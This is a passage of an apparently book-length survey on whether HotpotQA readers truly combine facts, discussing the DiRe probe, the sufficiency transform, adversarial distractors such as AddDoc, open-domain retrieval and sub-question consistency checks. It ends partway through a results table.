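They tested two readers trained on HotpotQA. One was their own version of the 2018 baseline, a recurrent network, which processes text word by word. The other used XLNet, a pretrained language model similar to BERT but able to accept longer inputs, so it could read all ten paragraphs at once. The recurrent model scored 60.2 answer F1 and the XLNet model scored 71.9.

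By this measure, only 17.5 of XLNet's 71.9 points came from combining facts. The recurrent model got about as many points this way, even though its total was almost 12 points lower. On the joint test of answers and supporting paragraphs, XLNet was 14 points ahead, but only 3 of those points came from combining facts. Across all five tests that Trivedi and colleagues ran, they attributed between 10.5 and 21.6 points of XLNet's score to combining facts. If the probe is right, models improved on HotpotQA between 2018 and 2020 mostly by getting better at finding facts separately.

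Guo and colleagues repeated the measurement with four readers and called the difference between the two scores real multi-hop reasoning. Two of the readers, DFGN and HGN, add a graph network to BERT.

| Reader | Answer F1 | DiRe score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.2 | 47.5 | 26.7 |
| XLNet | 76.2 | 50.3 | 25.9 |
| DFGN | 71.7 | 44.5 | 27.2 |
| HGN | 73.3 | 47.0 | 26.3 |

The graph networks made almost no difference, although they are designed to connect paragraphs. But XLNet's difference is 25.9 here and 17.5 in the original study. Guo and colleagues first selected the most relevant of the ten paragraphs, which may explain some of the gap. Because the difference depends on the set-up, it is safer to compare readers within one study than to treat it as the amount of reasoning a model does.

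Readers that generate an answer word by word instead of marking a span show the same pattern. In *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023), the larger version of such a reader scored higher than the smaller one on both normal answer F1 (79.4 versus 75.2) and the probe (53.5 versus 51.1). Some training methods lower the probe score, but a prompted language model, Llama-2-13B, still reached 44.2 F1 on a version of the probe in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024).

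### Choosing supporting facts one at a time

HotpotQA's supporting facts were meant to test whether a model had followed the reasoning behind an answer. A model can usually recognise one gold paragraph without seeing the other. Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on the probe, which never gave it both gold paragraphs at once, and it scored 91.2 F1 on supporting paragraphs and 75.7 on supporting sentences. These scores are better evidence than the BERT reader's 73.9 F1 because training on the probe removes the tendency to return two paragraphs.

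Groeneveld, Khot and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Yet Strong Pipeline for HotpotQA*, reached the same conclusion by building a competitive system on that basis. They start from a question about where the 44th US president was born. The sentence "Obama was born in Hawaii" seems relevant only to a reader who already knows from another sentence that Obama was the 44th president. Most systems at the time therefore chose sentences jointly. Their system, Quark, does not:

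1. A BERT model scores every sentence for relevance to the question. It receives the question and the paragraph that contains the sentence, and no other paragraph.
2. A second BERT model reads the highest-scoring sentences together, as many as fit in its input, and finds the answer.
3. The scoring model runs again with the answer added to its input, and the system returns the best-scoring set of sentences from exactly two paragraphs.

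For 90% of the questions, the five sentences with the highest scores in step 1 included all the supporting sentences. A perfect ranking would have needed only the top three. Quark's F1 on supporting facts was 86.97, against 87.38 for HGN, but its joint F1 was slightly higher, at 72.26 against 71.45.

The 86.97 does not come entirely from independent selection, because step 3 uses an answer that step 2 found by reading several paragraphs together. Without the answer, the scoring model still reached 85.35. Limiting the selection to two paragraphs also helps, since it builds a regularity of the dataset into the system. Neither point changes the main result much. Groeneveld and colleagues conclude that finding the evidence in HotpotQA is not itself a multi-hop problem.

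Reading the chosen sentences together did help somewhat. Quark's answer F1 was 81.21, 14 points higher than single-paragraph BERT's. Most of the gain came from Quark's larger language model, but Quark was still about two points ahead when both systems used language models of the same size.

### What a correct guess shows

The probe removes a fact and checks whether the model still answers correctly. If it does, the model can answer without the fact, but it may still have used the fact when it was there. Trivedi and colleagues set out to find how much current models rely on disconnected reasoning, but they define the probe as measuring how much a model can score that way.

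A model that always connects facts could still do well on the probe. If the Cold War paragraph is missing and the model has to name a country, India is the sensible guess, because it is the only country in the text with a date of independence. This effect can be large. The graduate students whom Min and colleagues tested scored only about five points lower with one gold paragraph missing, so by the subtraction used for XLNet, combining facts would account for only those five points. The comparison is rough, since different students took the test with and without the full text, and only one of the two paragraphs was ever missing. But few people would conclude that the students hardly combined facts when they had the full text.

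Comparison questions make up about a fifth of HotpotQA, and most have two possible answers. A model that connects facts whenever it can, and guesses when it can't, would get about half of them right on the probe. That alone would add about ten points to its DiRe score.

The other worry is that shortened texts are unfamiliar to a model trained on full ones. To address this, Trivedi and colleagues ran the probe without fine-tuning and again after briefly fine-tuning the models on 1% and on 5% of the probe data, enough to make the new format familiar without changing the models much. The scores varied only marginally, and the reported results are averages over the three settings. Fine-tuning does not resolve the worry about guessing, because the training label is the answer whenever the shortened text still contains it, which rewards the model for answering when a fact is missing.

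Trivedi and colleagues also trained a control model, a version of XLNet that processes one paragraph at a time and so cannot connect facts. Its score on the probe was nearly identical to its normal score, which shows that the probe detects a model that never connects facts. The design almost guarantees this result, because the two shortened texts together contain all ten paragraphs. A model that scores each paragraph separately and keeps the best one will usually choose the same paragraph from the pair of shortened texts as from the full text. A harder check would test whether the probe wrongly counts a model known to connect facts as one that doesn't, but Trivedi and colleagues had no such model.

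The control also suggests that the DiRe scores miss some shortcuts. The one-paragraph XLNet scored 67.4 answer F1 on HotpotQA, only 4.5 points less than the full model. The full model's DiRe score was 54.4, or 59.8 when it was trained on the probe. The 59.8 was meant as an upper estimate of what disconnected reasoning can score on HotpotQA, but the one-paragraph model from the same study scored higher. The 17.5 points attributed to combining facts could therefore be too low, because the full model can guess on the probe, or too high, because it cannot use some shortcuts on shortened texts.

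Even a correct count of connected reasoning would include some unsound reasoning. Trivedi and colleagues point out that disconnected reasoning is only one way of failing to combine facts. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues with code words in two sentences, a model needed both words to find the label but did not have to understand either sentence. The DiRe probe would count such a model as connecting its facts.

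### Asking whether the evidence is complete

Trivedi and colleagues have a better answer to the worry about guessing, which is to let the model report that something is missing. A model that compares the years will notice when the Cold War paragraph has gone, whereas a model that matches keywords loosely will put the war of 1950 in its place and carry on. They built this into the dataset with what they call the *contrastive support sufficiency transform*, which replaces each question with a group. For the Cold War question there are three versions:

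| Paragraph removed | Correct label | Further output required |
|---|---|---|
| Cold War | Insufficient | None |
| India | Insufficient | None |
| One distractor, chosen at random | Sufficient | "India" and both supporting paragraphs |

Every version has nine paragraphs, so a model can't use the length of the text to guess the label. If the model labels any of the three versions wrongly, it scores 0 for the whole group. If all three labels are right, its score is the usual EM or F1 on the version with sufficient evidence. A model that labels everything "insufficient" therefore scores 0. With n supporting facts, the group has 2^n − 1 versions, one for each nonempty subset of the facts.

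Disconnected reasoning is still possible after the transform. A stricter keyword matcher could look for the exact words "Cold War", find none, and correctly label the text insufficient without comparing any dates. To measure how much disconnected reasoning is possible, Trivedi and colleagues also built a probe for the transformed dataset. It too has three versions of each question, which here lack the Cold War paragraph, the India paragraph, or both. The model has to recognise whether one gold paragraph or none is present, and find the answer and the supporting facts in whatever remains. A model that can do this could have labelled the original group correctly without connecting the facts.

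XLNet trained on this probe scored 40.7 F1 on answers, compared with 59.8 for XLNet trained on the probe for ordinary HotpotQA. Scores on the other measures were 12 to 26 points lower. The one-paragraph XLNet, which cannot connect facts, fell from 67.4 on HotpotQA to 44.1 on the transformed version. A simple rule labelled a transformed text sufficient if the model found more than one supporting paragraph in it. The transform therefore blocked a large share of the disconnected reasoning, but not all of it.

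The full XLNet also scored lower on the transformed dataset, by about 18 points of EM. Trivedi and colleagues checked two explanations that have nothing to do with reasoning:

- **Three chances to fail.** A group may be harder simply because the model has to get three things right. They made a control version with three copies of each question, each without a randomly chosen distractor, and required correct answers and supporting facts on all three. Scores barely fell.
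- **Wrong labels.** A distractor might contain the same information as the missing gold paragraph, so that the text is sufficient after all. For 115 questions, crowd workers judged whether a random distractor could take the place of a gold paragraph, and it could in only two cases. From this, Trivedi and colleagues estimated that a person would lose about 6 points on the transformed dataset.

The estimate of 6 points depends on what the workers counted as sufficient. For 34% of the bridge questions that Min and colleagues classified, the paragraph with the answer is enough, whatever other paragraphs come with it. The crowd workers must have used a stricter standard, probably requiring the text to confirm every condition in the question. Readers with a looser standard would lose more points, for instance by labelling the Kaiser Ventures text sufficient when only the company's paragraph is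 present. Trivedi and colleagues did not measure how well people do on the transformed dataset.

High scores on the transformed dataset would be good evidence, but not proof, that a model uses all the facts, because a model may treat a text with missing paragraphs differently from a complete one. The transform also encourages models to combine facts without checking whether the combination makes sense.

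### Traces left by the missing paragraph

A more recent objection is that a model may detect the deletion without following the chain. Gold paragraphs tend to share words with the question, so a text without one of them resembles the question less. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on MuSiQue by training a classifier to tell complete sets of passages from sets with one step removed, using only surface features such as word overlap with the question and text length. The classifier reached a paired AUC of 0.922, where chance is 0.5. Paired AUC is the share of pairs in which the classifier gives the complete set the higher score, with ties counting half. Trivedi and colleagues had matched the number of paragraphs in their versions but not the overlap with the question, so their test is open to the same objection.

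Replacing text instead of deleting it might avoid the problem. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* proposes swapping one part of an input for the same part of another example, which leaves the input complete. Trivedi and colleagues recommend replacing facts in texts where the order of the sentences matters, since a gap there could be obvious. ChainCheck replaces a single name. For the bonobo question, it would put a different animal's name in the paragraph about the bonobo and leave the reserve's paragraph unchanged. The two paragraphs would then refer to different animals, breaking the chain while barely changing the overlap. On MuSiQue, this method lowered the surface classifier's score to 0.568.

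But it left a different trace. On 2,214 pairs from HotpotQA, Han and colleagues used a language model to rate how natural each passage was on its own. These ratings distinguished the original from the altered version almost every time, with an AUC of 0.997, apparently because an unexpected name is easy to spot in an otherwise fluent passage. They therefore added a version in which the new name appears in both paragraphs, so that the text is altered but the chain holds. On a separate set of 2,276 HotpotQA pairs, five of six trained systems responded more strongly to the alteration than to the broken chain. The comparison isn't exact, because the version with an intact chain has two altered paragraphs and the version with a broken chain has only one. But the broader problem they raise is hard to avoid, because breaking a chain always requires changing the text.

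*MuSiQue*, by the same team as the DiRe probe, notes that the probe can only remove supporting facts and depends on annotations that may be incomplete. Its own check leaves the text unchanged and blanks out the intermediate answer in the sub-question. For the bonobo, the second sub-question would become "What was [blank] formerly called?", and the question passes only if a strong model then fails to find the pygmy chimpanzee. This check requires a dataset that includes sub-questions, which HotpotQA does not. Questions chosen this way also have much lower DiRe scores.

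### Facts the model already knows

A model may also answer without a paragraph because it learned the missing fact in pretraining. If XLNet has learned that the Cold War began in 1947, it can compare that year with the date of India's independence when the Cold War paragraph is missing. Trivedi and colleagues accept that their probe unfairly penalises such a model, which does connect the facts. They argue that the sufficiency test reduces the problem, because a model that connects information is better able to detect a missing paragraph. But a model that learned the fact in pretraining might still fail to detect that anything is missing, and then lose the points for the whole group.

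This was a side issue for the question-answering models of 2020, but it matters much more for current language models. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave 300 HotpotQA questions to three models released in 2026 and deleted the supporting sentences of one gold paragraph at a time. As a control, they deleted a similar amount of background text. Average accuracy was 81.2% with the full text, 81.5% in the control and 69.7% without one set of supporting sentences, so the models responded to the missing evidence and not just to the shorter text.

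Yet when a model had answered correctly with the full text, deleting one set of supporting sentences led to a wrong answer only 16.6% of the time. Each question has two such deletions, so even if all the failures came from the same one, that deletion would have changed only about a third of the correct answers. For a bridge question, one deletion normally removes the sentence that contains the answer, and a model that relied on that sentence should fail nearly every time. Shortcuts in the text therefore can't be the whole explanation, and many answers must have come from the models' memory or from other sentences left in the text. Tao and colleagues state that their measure shows whether a correct answer stays correct after a deletion, not whether the model used the corresponding reasoning step internally.

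To separate memory from shortcuts, researchers can also test a model without any evidence. *Demystifying deep search* (2025), which builds questions for search agents, keeps a question only if a language model fails on it without evidence and again with any single piece of evidence missing. *XHotpotQA* (2026) proposes running each question with both gold paragraphs, with only the one that names the bridge entity, with only the one that contains the answer, and with neither. The gain from the complete chain is then

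G = M(both) − max{M(bridge only), M(answer only), M(neither)},

where M is the model's score. A positive gain means that the model benefits from having both paragraphs, although *XHotpotQA* also warns that this does not prove faithful reasoning inside the model. For the Cold War question, G is 0 if the model names India from its paragraph alone, whether by matching keywords or by remembering when the Cold War began.

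All these tests remove evidence. Jiang and Bansal instead kept both gold paragraphs and added misleading ones. Trivedi and colleagues compared the two approaches on HotpotQA by training XLNet to find answers and supporting sentences without connecting the facts. The model scored 47 F1 on the dataset with misleading paragraphs, 36 on the one with the sufficiency transform, and 33 on a version with both.

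## Testing models with misleading paragraphs

An added paragraph can lead a model that takes a shortcut to a wrong answer. Suppose a question asks for the head office of a company where a singer once worked, and a model answers by finding the only sentence in the text about a head office. If an added paragraph gives the head office of a second company, the model has two candidates and no way to choose between them. A model that first works out where the singer worked still has only one candidate. The text still contains all the facts, so a model that connects them doesn't have to guess, whereas it may have to on the DiRe probe.

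Jia and Liang (2017) introduced this method for single-hop questions in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. Their program turned SQuAD questions into statements about something else. For example, it turned "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" into "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. Sixteen published models scored between 30 and 56 F1 when one of the remaining sentences, picked at random, was added to the end of each paragraph. Most had scored between 70 and 81 without it. Human scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2.

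A misleading paragraph for a multi-hop question should match the last step of the question but not an earlier one, so that only a model that skips the earlier step answers from it.

### How AddDoc builds a fake paragraph

Jiang and Bansal designed *AddDoc* to do this for HotpotQA. One of their examples asks where the company that Sachin Warrier once worked for as a software engineer has its headquarters. Warrier is a singer in the film industry of Kerala, in southern India. The first gold paragraph names his former employer, Tata Consultancy Services, and the second places its headquarters in Mumbai. None of the distractors mentions a headquarters, so a model can find "Mumbai" without reading about Warrier. AddDoc blocks this shortcut in four steps:

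1. **Copy the paragraph that contains the answer.** The copy describes an Indian information technology company with headquarters in Mumbai.
2. **Change the answer.** AddDoc looks through the ten words closest to "Mumbai" in GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words with similar uses lie near one another. It chooses "Delhi". If none of the ten is suitable, it takes a random answer from another question. In a longer answer it changes a single word, which is how "World's Best Goalkeeper" became "World's Best Defender".
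3. **Replace the bridge entity.** If only the city changed, the text would place Tata's headquarters in both Mumbai and Delhi, and "Delhi" would be a legitimate answer. AddDoc therefore replaces the title of the copied paragraph with a random title from the dataset, here "Valencia Street Circuit". If the title of the other gold paragraph occurs in the copy, AddDoc replaces that too.
4. **Balance the titles.** The new title appears nowhere else in the text, so a model could learn to ignore any paragraph whose title no other paragraph mentions. To prevent this, AddDoc adds another paragraph from the dataset that mentions Valencia Street Circuit.

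Each added paragraph replaces an original distractor, so the model still reads ten paragraphs. The fake paragraph now describes Valencia Street Circuit Limited, an Indian technology company with headquarters in "Delhi, Maharashtra". Jiang and Bansal did not apply AddDoc to comparison questions because they thought these already require both paragraphs.

They made two checks by hand. First, they examined 50 bridge questions and found that 26 (52%) had a shortcut that skipped the first step. The share is 69% by Min and colleagues' classification, but both samples are small and the two teams judged the questions separately. They also looked for fake paragraphs that contradicted the true answer, which could happen if something other than a title linked the fake paragraph to the other gold paragraph. They found none in 50 examples. With a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high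 as about 6%, but even that would explain little of the fall in scores that followed.

### What the fakes did to the scores

Jiang and Bansal tested the 2018 HotpotQA baseline and their own model, which reads the text in two steps and focuses on a different part of the question in each. They trained their model to find the bridge entity as well as the answer. They tested each model with and without training on supporting facts, and usually added four fake paragraphs for each gold paragraph that contained the answer. They report exact match (EM) because F1 would give many fake answers partial credit.

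| Model | Ordinary training, original text | Ordinary training, with fakes | Trained on fakes, original text | Trained on fakes, with fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.32 | 26.67 | 41.55 | 37.65 |
| Baseline, supporting facts | 43.12 | 34.00 | 45.12 | 44.65 |
| Two-step model | 47.68 | 34.71 | 45.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-step model, supporting facts | 46.41 | 32.30 | 47.08 | 46.87 |

The baseline's score fell by more than a third. AddDoc doesn't change comparison questions, so the whole loss comes from bridge questions, where the score fell by about 20 points.

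Jiang and Bansal then looked at questions that the baseline trained on supporting facts had answered correctly before the fake paragraphs were added and got wrong afterwards. In 96.3% of them, the new answer included text from at least one fake paragraph. Some of these answers were very long, because the baseline chooses the start and end of an answer separately and sometimes put them in different paragraphs. Even so, far fewer of the wrong answers would have included text from a fake if the errors had been spread randomly across the ten paragraphs. The model was drawn to the fakes, as one would expect if it was matching the last part of the question.

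For the last two columns of the table, Jiang and Bansal retrained the models on the ordinary training set plus 40% of the altered training questions. The baseline recovered to 37.65. With supporting facts it reached 44.65, slightly more than it had originally scored without fake paragraphs.

They took the results for supporting facts as a sign that these labels encourage a model to complete the first step. Later evidence does not support this as a general rule. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering* (2023), models trained to predict supporting sentences and the entities along the chain were no more robust on adversarial versions of 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA than models trained only on answers. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the score of the model trained only on answers fell the least.

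### Recovery without combining

The baseline may have recovered because training on fakes forced it to use the paragraph on Warrier, or because it learned to recognise fakes in some other way. Jia and Liang had already seen the second happen. When they trained BiDAF on paragraphs with an added sentence, its F1 on such paragraphs rose from 34.8 to 70.4, close to its score on the originals. But when they moved the sentence from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, against 34.3 for a model trained only on the original paragraphs. The retrained model had apparently learned to skip the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

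Jiang and Bansal guarded against the first of these habits by inserting the fake paragraphs at random positions. Moving all the fakes to the front made almost no difference to the retrained models. Using eight fakes instead of four lowered the retrained baseline's score from 37.65 to 34.14. Models trained without balanced titles did equally well on the balanced test, so the models had not been counting titles. But every fake in training and testing came from the same procedure, and a model could recognise a racing circuit that sells information technology services as odd without reasoning about Warrier.

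Min and colleagues tested how much retraining helps single-paragraph BERT, which cannot combine facts from different paragraphs. They used real Wikipedia paragraphs, so nothing in the text was false. For each question, they took the 50 paragraphs most similar to it by tf-idf, ran the model on each, and kept the eight with the lowest y_empty, meaning those the model scored as most likely to contain the answer. Fewer than 10% of these were among the original distractors. In a second version, they first limited the 50 to paragraphs about the same type of entity as the gold paragraphs, to prevent type matching.

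| Tested on | Trained on original distractors | Trained on the new distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original distractors | 67.08 | 59.12 |
| New distractors | 46.84 | 60.10 |
| New distractors of the right type | 40.73 | 58.42 |

The new distractors lowered single-paragraph BERT's F1 by 20 points, and retraining restored 13 of them. The model reads each paragraph separately, so it cannot have recovered by learning to combine them. One likely reason for the recovery is that Min and colleagues picked the distractors to fool one particular trained model, and a newly trained model makes different mistakes. Retraining also lowered the model's score on the original distractors by eight points, so the model seems to have replaced one set of cues with another.

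Recovery after retraining therefore does not show that a model has learned to combine facts. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, give a way to interpret it. They continue training a model on a small number of the difficult examples and compare its scores on the old and new tests:

- If the gap closes and the old score holds, the original training data probably lacked variety, and the model was able to handle the new examples all along.
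- If neither score moves, the model itself probably has a weakness.
- If the old score falls, the two datasets differ in some systematic way, such as a clue that is present in only one of them.

Their numerical reasoning test shows that a model can close a performance gap without learning the skill being tested. An inference model regained all the accuracy it had lost on a set of arithmetic problems after training on 100 examples, which is far too few to learn arithmetic. The set was flawed because 35% of its examples contained "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those had the same label. Three simple rules were enough to exceed 80% accuracy on the set.

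Under this scheme, the retraining of single-paragraph BERT belongs with the systematic differences. The baseline with supporting facts belongs with the gaps in training data, because its performance gap closed without harm to its old score. The match is loose, since Jiang and Bansal retrained on tens of thousands of altered questions rather than a few hundred. Even a closed performance gap would show only that the model can learn to pass this test, not how it does so.

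### One-paragraph readers on AddDoc

A fake from AddDoc is a near copy of the true answer paragraph. A reader that processes paragraphs separately should have no way to tell which one is true, unless the fake looks wrong in itself, so a low score for such a reader would show that the test works. Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020) report scores for this kind of reader in *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, although they were studying something else. Their reader uses RoBERTa, a pretrained model similar to BERT, and processes one paragraph at a time. They tested one version trained only on single-hop questions and another trained on all of HotpotQA. For comparison, they list two stronger systems, the graph networks HGN and SAE.

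All four models were tested on the original HotpotQA, Jiang and Bansal's set with fake paragraphs, and a third set with new distractors that were not meant to mislead. An earlier team had made the third set by running the original search procedure again and excluding the paragraphs it had returned the first time. HGN's scores on the last two sets are approximate because its version of Wikipedia did not match theirs.

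| Reader | Original HotpotQA | AddDoc | New ordinary distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, single-hop training | 66.7 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| RoBERTa, all of HotpotQA | 77.0 | 65.2 | 67.1 |
| SAE | 80.2 | 61.1 | 62.6 |
| HGN | 82.2 | 78.9 | 76.1 |

The one-paragraph reader trained on all of HotpotQA still scored 65.2 F1 on text containing AddDoc's misleading paragraphs, even though it had seen none in training. A reader can therefore still do well on AddDoc by reading one paragraph at a time. The score is somewhat inflated because F1 gives partial credit when the fake and true answers share words, but the larger reasons for it have to do with the questions.

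The third test shows that a drop on AddDoc does not in general measure how often a model takes shortcuts. SAE lost about 18 points when it received new distractors that nobody had chosen to mislead it, and only 1.5 more with the fakes. The RoBERTa reader trained on HotpotQA lost about 10 points with the ordinary replacements and about 12 with the fakes. Both models seem to depend on something peculiar to the original distractors, and most of the loss seems to come from changing them at all. The finding about the 2018 baseline still holds, because its wrong answers came overwhelmingly from the fakes. A fair estimate of the harm done by the fakes would subtract the loss caused by ordinary replacement distractors.

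In the first two rows, the version trained on all of HotpotQA led the version trained on single-hop questions by about 10 points on the original test. With either kind of new distractor, its lead shrank to about a point.

### What an unchanged score shows

HGN lost only about three points on AddDoc. *Self-Assembling Modular Networks for Interpretable Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2019), a follow-up by Jiang and Bansal, also reports a modest loss for a network with separate modules for finding a fact, moving from it to the next one and comparing two facts. The network's EM fell from 50.13 to 44.70 when misleading paragraphs were added, while the baseline's fell from 43.12 to 34.00. Training on misleading paragraphs brought the network back up to 49.25. Jiang and Bansal conclude that the network had learned to combine facts better.

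That is a reasonable explanation for a small loss, but there are others. A model might recognise fakes as unnatural text or rely on a shortcut that the fakes do not block. Guo and colleagues found that the part of HGN's score that came from combining facts was about the same as for a plain BERT reader. They tested a weaker version of HGN, so the two results do not strictly conflict, but they show that resisting fakes does not guarantee that a model connects facts well. Similarly, Trivedi and colleagues found that adding AddDoc's paragraphs to HotpotQA had only a minor effect on the EM score XLNet could reach when trained to answer without connecting facts.

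A further problem with using tests like AddDoc on large language models is that these tests assume a model matches words. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* argues that large language models may skip steps by using subtler cues.

Many questions can also be answered from a single paragraph whatever misleading paragraph is added, unless the addition makes the question ambiguous. Jiang and Bansal give the example "Who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut?" The paragraph on *The Babadook* is enough to answer it, because it identifies the film as Kent's directorial debut and names the producers. A fake paragraph that kept Kent's name but changed the producers would give the question a second correct answer, since it would also describe her first film. If the fake left out her name, a reader could rule it out by reading only the fake.

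Min and colleagues classify 34% of bridge questions as single-hop regardless of the distractors. AddDoc can have little effect on these questions, and it doesn't change comparison questions. Together, the two groups make up nearly half of the HotpotQA development set. A model could score well on them while reading one paragraph at a time, at least on the bridge questions.

Jiang and Bansal advise question writers to keep the last sub-question vague, which leaves room for good distractors. "What was he voted by the IFFHS in 1992?" is so detailed that few other paragraphs will match it. They contrast it with the question about the government position of the actress who played Corliss Archer, where the last sub-question gives a model little to match and a paragraph about another official could easily compete. Min and colleagues gave the same question as an example of weak distractors. Its wording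 left room for a good distractor, but the search for distractors had not found one.

### Attacking one step of the chain

AddDoc always changes the bridge entity and the answer. In *Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack for Multi-hop Question Answering*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021) instead choose which reasoning step to attack, to find where a model goes wrong. They link the entities in the text into a graph, trace the path from the question to the answer, and use a trained BERT model to divide the question into the parts that match each step. They then change the words for one step and turn the result into a statement with a fake answer.

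Ding and colleagues inserted a misleading sentence at a random place in every paragraph of the text given to a model. One question asks which island lies 808 nautical miles northwest of the capital of Hawaii. Answering it takes two steps, from Hawaii to its capital, Honolulu, and from Honolulu to the island of Laysan. They changed the second step to produce a sentence that places "the island of Guangzhou" 808 litres per second southwest of the capital of Hawaii, and the model changed its answer from Laysan to Guangzhou. The sentence has most of the question's words, but it is nonsense and so doesn't contradict the true answer.

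They tested the 2018 baseline and two graph networks, DFGN and SAE, and report these EM scores:

| Model | Original text | With added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.5 | 29.9 |
| DFGN | 55.9 | 25.6 |
| SAE | 67.7 | 43.0 |

DFGN is designed to move through the text from entity to entity, but it did worse than the simple baseline when the sentences were added. Of the wrong answers, 51.1% were the fake answer. DFGN's EM fell from 54.8 to 16.4 on bridge questions that follow a chain, but only from 82.6 to 74.4 on yes/no comparisons, where the added sentence is less likely to mislead it.

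DFGN scored 16.4 on these bridge questions when the added sentence changed only the first step of the question, and 17.1 when it changed only the second. Ding and colleagues suggest that models match words in the second step, but a gap of 0.7 points is too small to support this. DFGN scored much higher, 28.5, when the sentence changed both steps, so a sentence that matches half of the question exactly is more misleading than one that matches all of it loosely.

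Ding and colleagues also compared their method with AddDoc on bridge questions. DFGN's EM was 19.2 with their sentences and 38.9 with AddDoc's paragraphs. The comparison is uneven because their method repeats a false statement in every paragraph. They also give a starting score of 65.3 here, but their own breakdown by question type implies about 54. The ranking of the two methods may be right, but the sizes of the drops are unreliable.

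When retrained only on altered texts, the baseline scored 49.0 on the altered test but 41.0 on the original one. Misleading sentences should not make questions easier, so the model has probably found something in them that gives the answer away. The fake answer appears in every paragraph, so the model may be using it to identify the type of answer needed while ruling out the fake itself. Ding and colleagues treat this as overfitting and recommend mixing in a smaller share of altered texts. With 25% added to the original training set, the baseline scored 43.0 on the original test and 41.9 on the altered one.

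### Searching all of Wikipedia

The last way to strengthen distractors is to use a very large number of them, as in the full-wiki, or *open-domain*, version of HotpotQA. Many actresses with Wikipedia articles have held government positions, so in principle the Corliss Archer question once again requires both steps.

Single-paragraph BERT did much worse in this setting. Min and colleagues gave it the ten paragraphs that a tf-idf search ranked highest and trained it further on wrong paragraphs from such searches. It scored 38.40 F1, compared with 67.08 in the standard version. That might look like proof that the open-domain questions require combining facts, but most of the problem was in the search:

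| Text given to the one-paragraph model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Two gold paragraphs and eight distractors | 67.08 |
| 10 retrieved paragraphs | 38.40 |
| 500 retrieved paragraphs | 39.12 |
| 500 retrieved paragraphs and the two gold paragraphs | 53.12 |

Retrieving fifty times as many paragraphs raised the score by less than a point, because the search often missed the gold paragraphs even among its top 500 results. Adding the gold paragraphs by hand raised the score by 14 points. The bonobo question, for example, does not contain the word "bonobo", so a search that matches words can easily miss the paragraph on the bonobo. A model that never receives the paragraph with the answer will fail even if it can combine the facts.

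The model still scored 14 points lower with about 500 distractors than with eight (53.12 versus 67.08). Some of that loss may come from questions that now need two paragraphs, and some from the model having more chances to pick a wrong paragraph. Either way, the model scored over 50 without being able to combine paragraphs, and Min and colleagues conclude that even 500 distractors of this kind are not enough.

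Open-domain questions do require a system to connect facts while it searches for evidence. To find the bonobo paragraph, it has to answer the first sub-question, which means reading about the reserve to learn which animal to look up. The Cognitive Graph system searches this way, collecting names from each paragraph it finds and using them to find more paragraphs. It scored 48.87 on the hidden test set, at least eight points higher than the other systems that Min and colleagues list. Once a system has found the bonobo paragraph, though, it can still take "pygmy chimpanzee" from that paragraph alone.

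## Asking the sub-questions one at a time

A model that answers a question in steps should also be able to answer each step as a separate question. If it reached "pygmy chimpanzee" by first finding which animal the reserve protects, it should be able to name that animal when asked. Researchers can test this by asking simpler questions about the same text, without deleting paragraphs or adding misleading ones.

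Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) tested three question-answering models on 1,000 HotpotQA questions and the two sub-questions of each. They counted how often a model got the whole question right but a sub-question wrong.

### Making the sub-questions

HotpotQA has no sub-questions, so Tang and colleagues made their own, for bridge questions only. One of these asks in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York police detective. One gold paragraph describes that film, *End of Days*, released in 1999. The other is about "Oh My God", a Guns N' Roses song released in 1999 on the film's soundtrack. One distractor describes *True Lies*, an earlier Schwarzenegger film. The procedure has three steps:

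1. **Split the question.** The splitter comes from DecompRC, the system introduced in *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring*. It is a small network that predicts where to cut the question, trained on only 400 labelled examples. Hand-written rules then turn the pieces into two sub-questions, leaving a blank in the second where the film's title belongs.
2. **Find the bridge entity.** This is usually the title of one of the gold paragraphs. If only one title occurs in the other paragraph, the program picks that one, as with "End of Days", which occurs in the paragraph on the song. If neither does, it picks the title that shares more words with the other paragraph. If both do, it picks the one that is missing from the question and the answer. The chosen title becomes the intermediate answer and fills the blank.
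3. **Check by hand.** An annotator read the question, the sub-questions, all the answers and the two gold paragraphs. The annotator discarded questions that had wrong answers or needed only one step, and corrected the rest. In this example, "Which movie starring" became "Which movie stars".

The first sub-question asks for the film, and the second is "What year did Guns N Roses perform a promo for End of Days?" One model answered "1999" to both the whole question and the second sub-question, but wrongly answered "True Lies" to the first. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model found the year by matching "Guns N Roses" with the words around the answer.

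The annotator saw the gold paragraphs without the distractors, as HotpotQA's question writers had, so the hand check could not remove questions that are answerable from one paragraph because their distractors are weak.

### Failure rates

The three readers were DFGN, DecompRC and CogQA, the Cognitive Graph system that searches from name to name. DecompRC is the only one that normally answers sub-questions. It splits a question in several ways, gives the parts to a single-hop reader and chooses among the resulting answers.

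The average scores look unremarkable. DFGN scored 72.0 F1 on the whole questions, 68.5 on the first sub-questions and 60.8 on the second, and CogQA did slightly better on the sub-questions than on the whole. But averages do not show whether a reader got a question and its own steps right together. For that, Tang and colleagues sorted the 1,000 examples into eight groups, using exact match:

| Whole question | First sub-question | Second sub-question | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
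|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 23.0% | 31.3% | 26.7% |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 9.7% | 7.2% | 5.8% |
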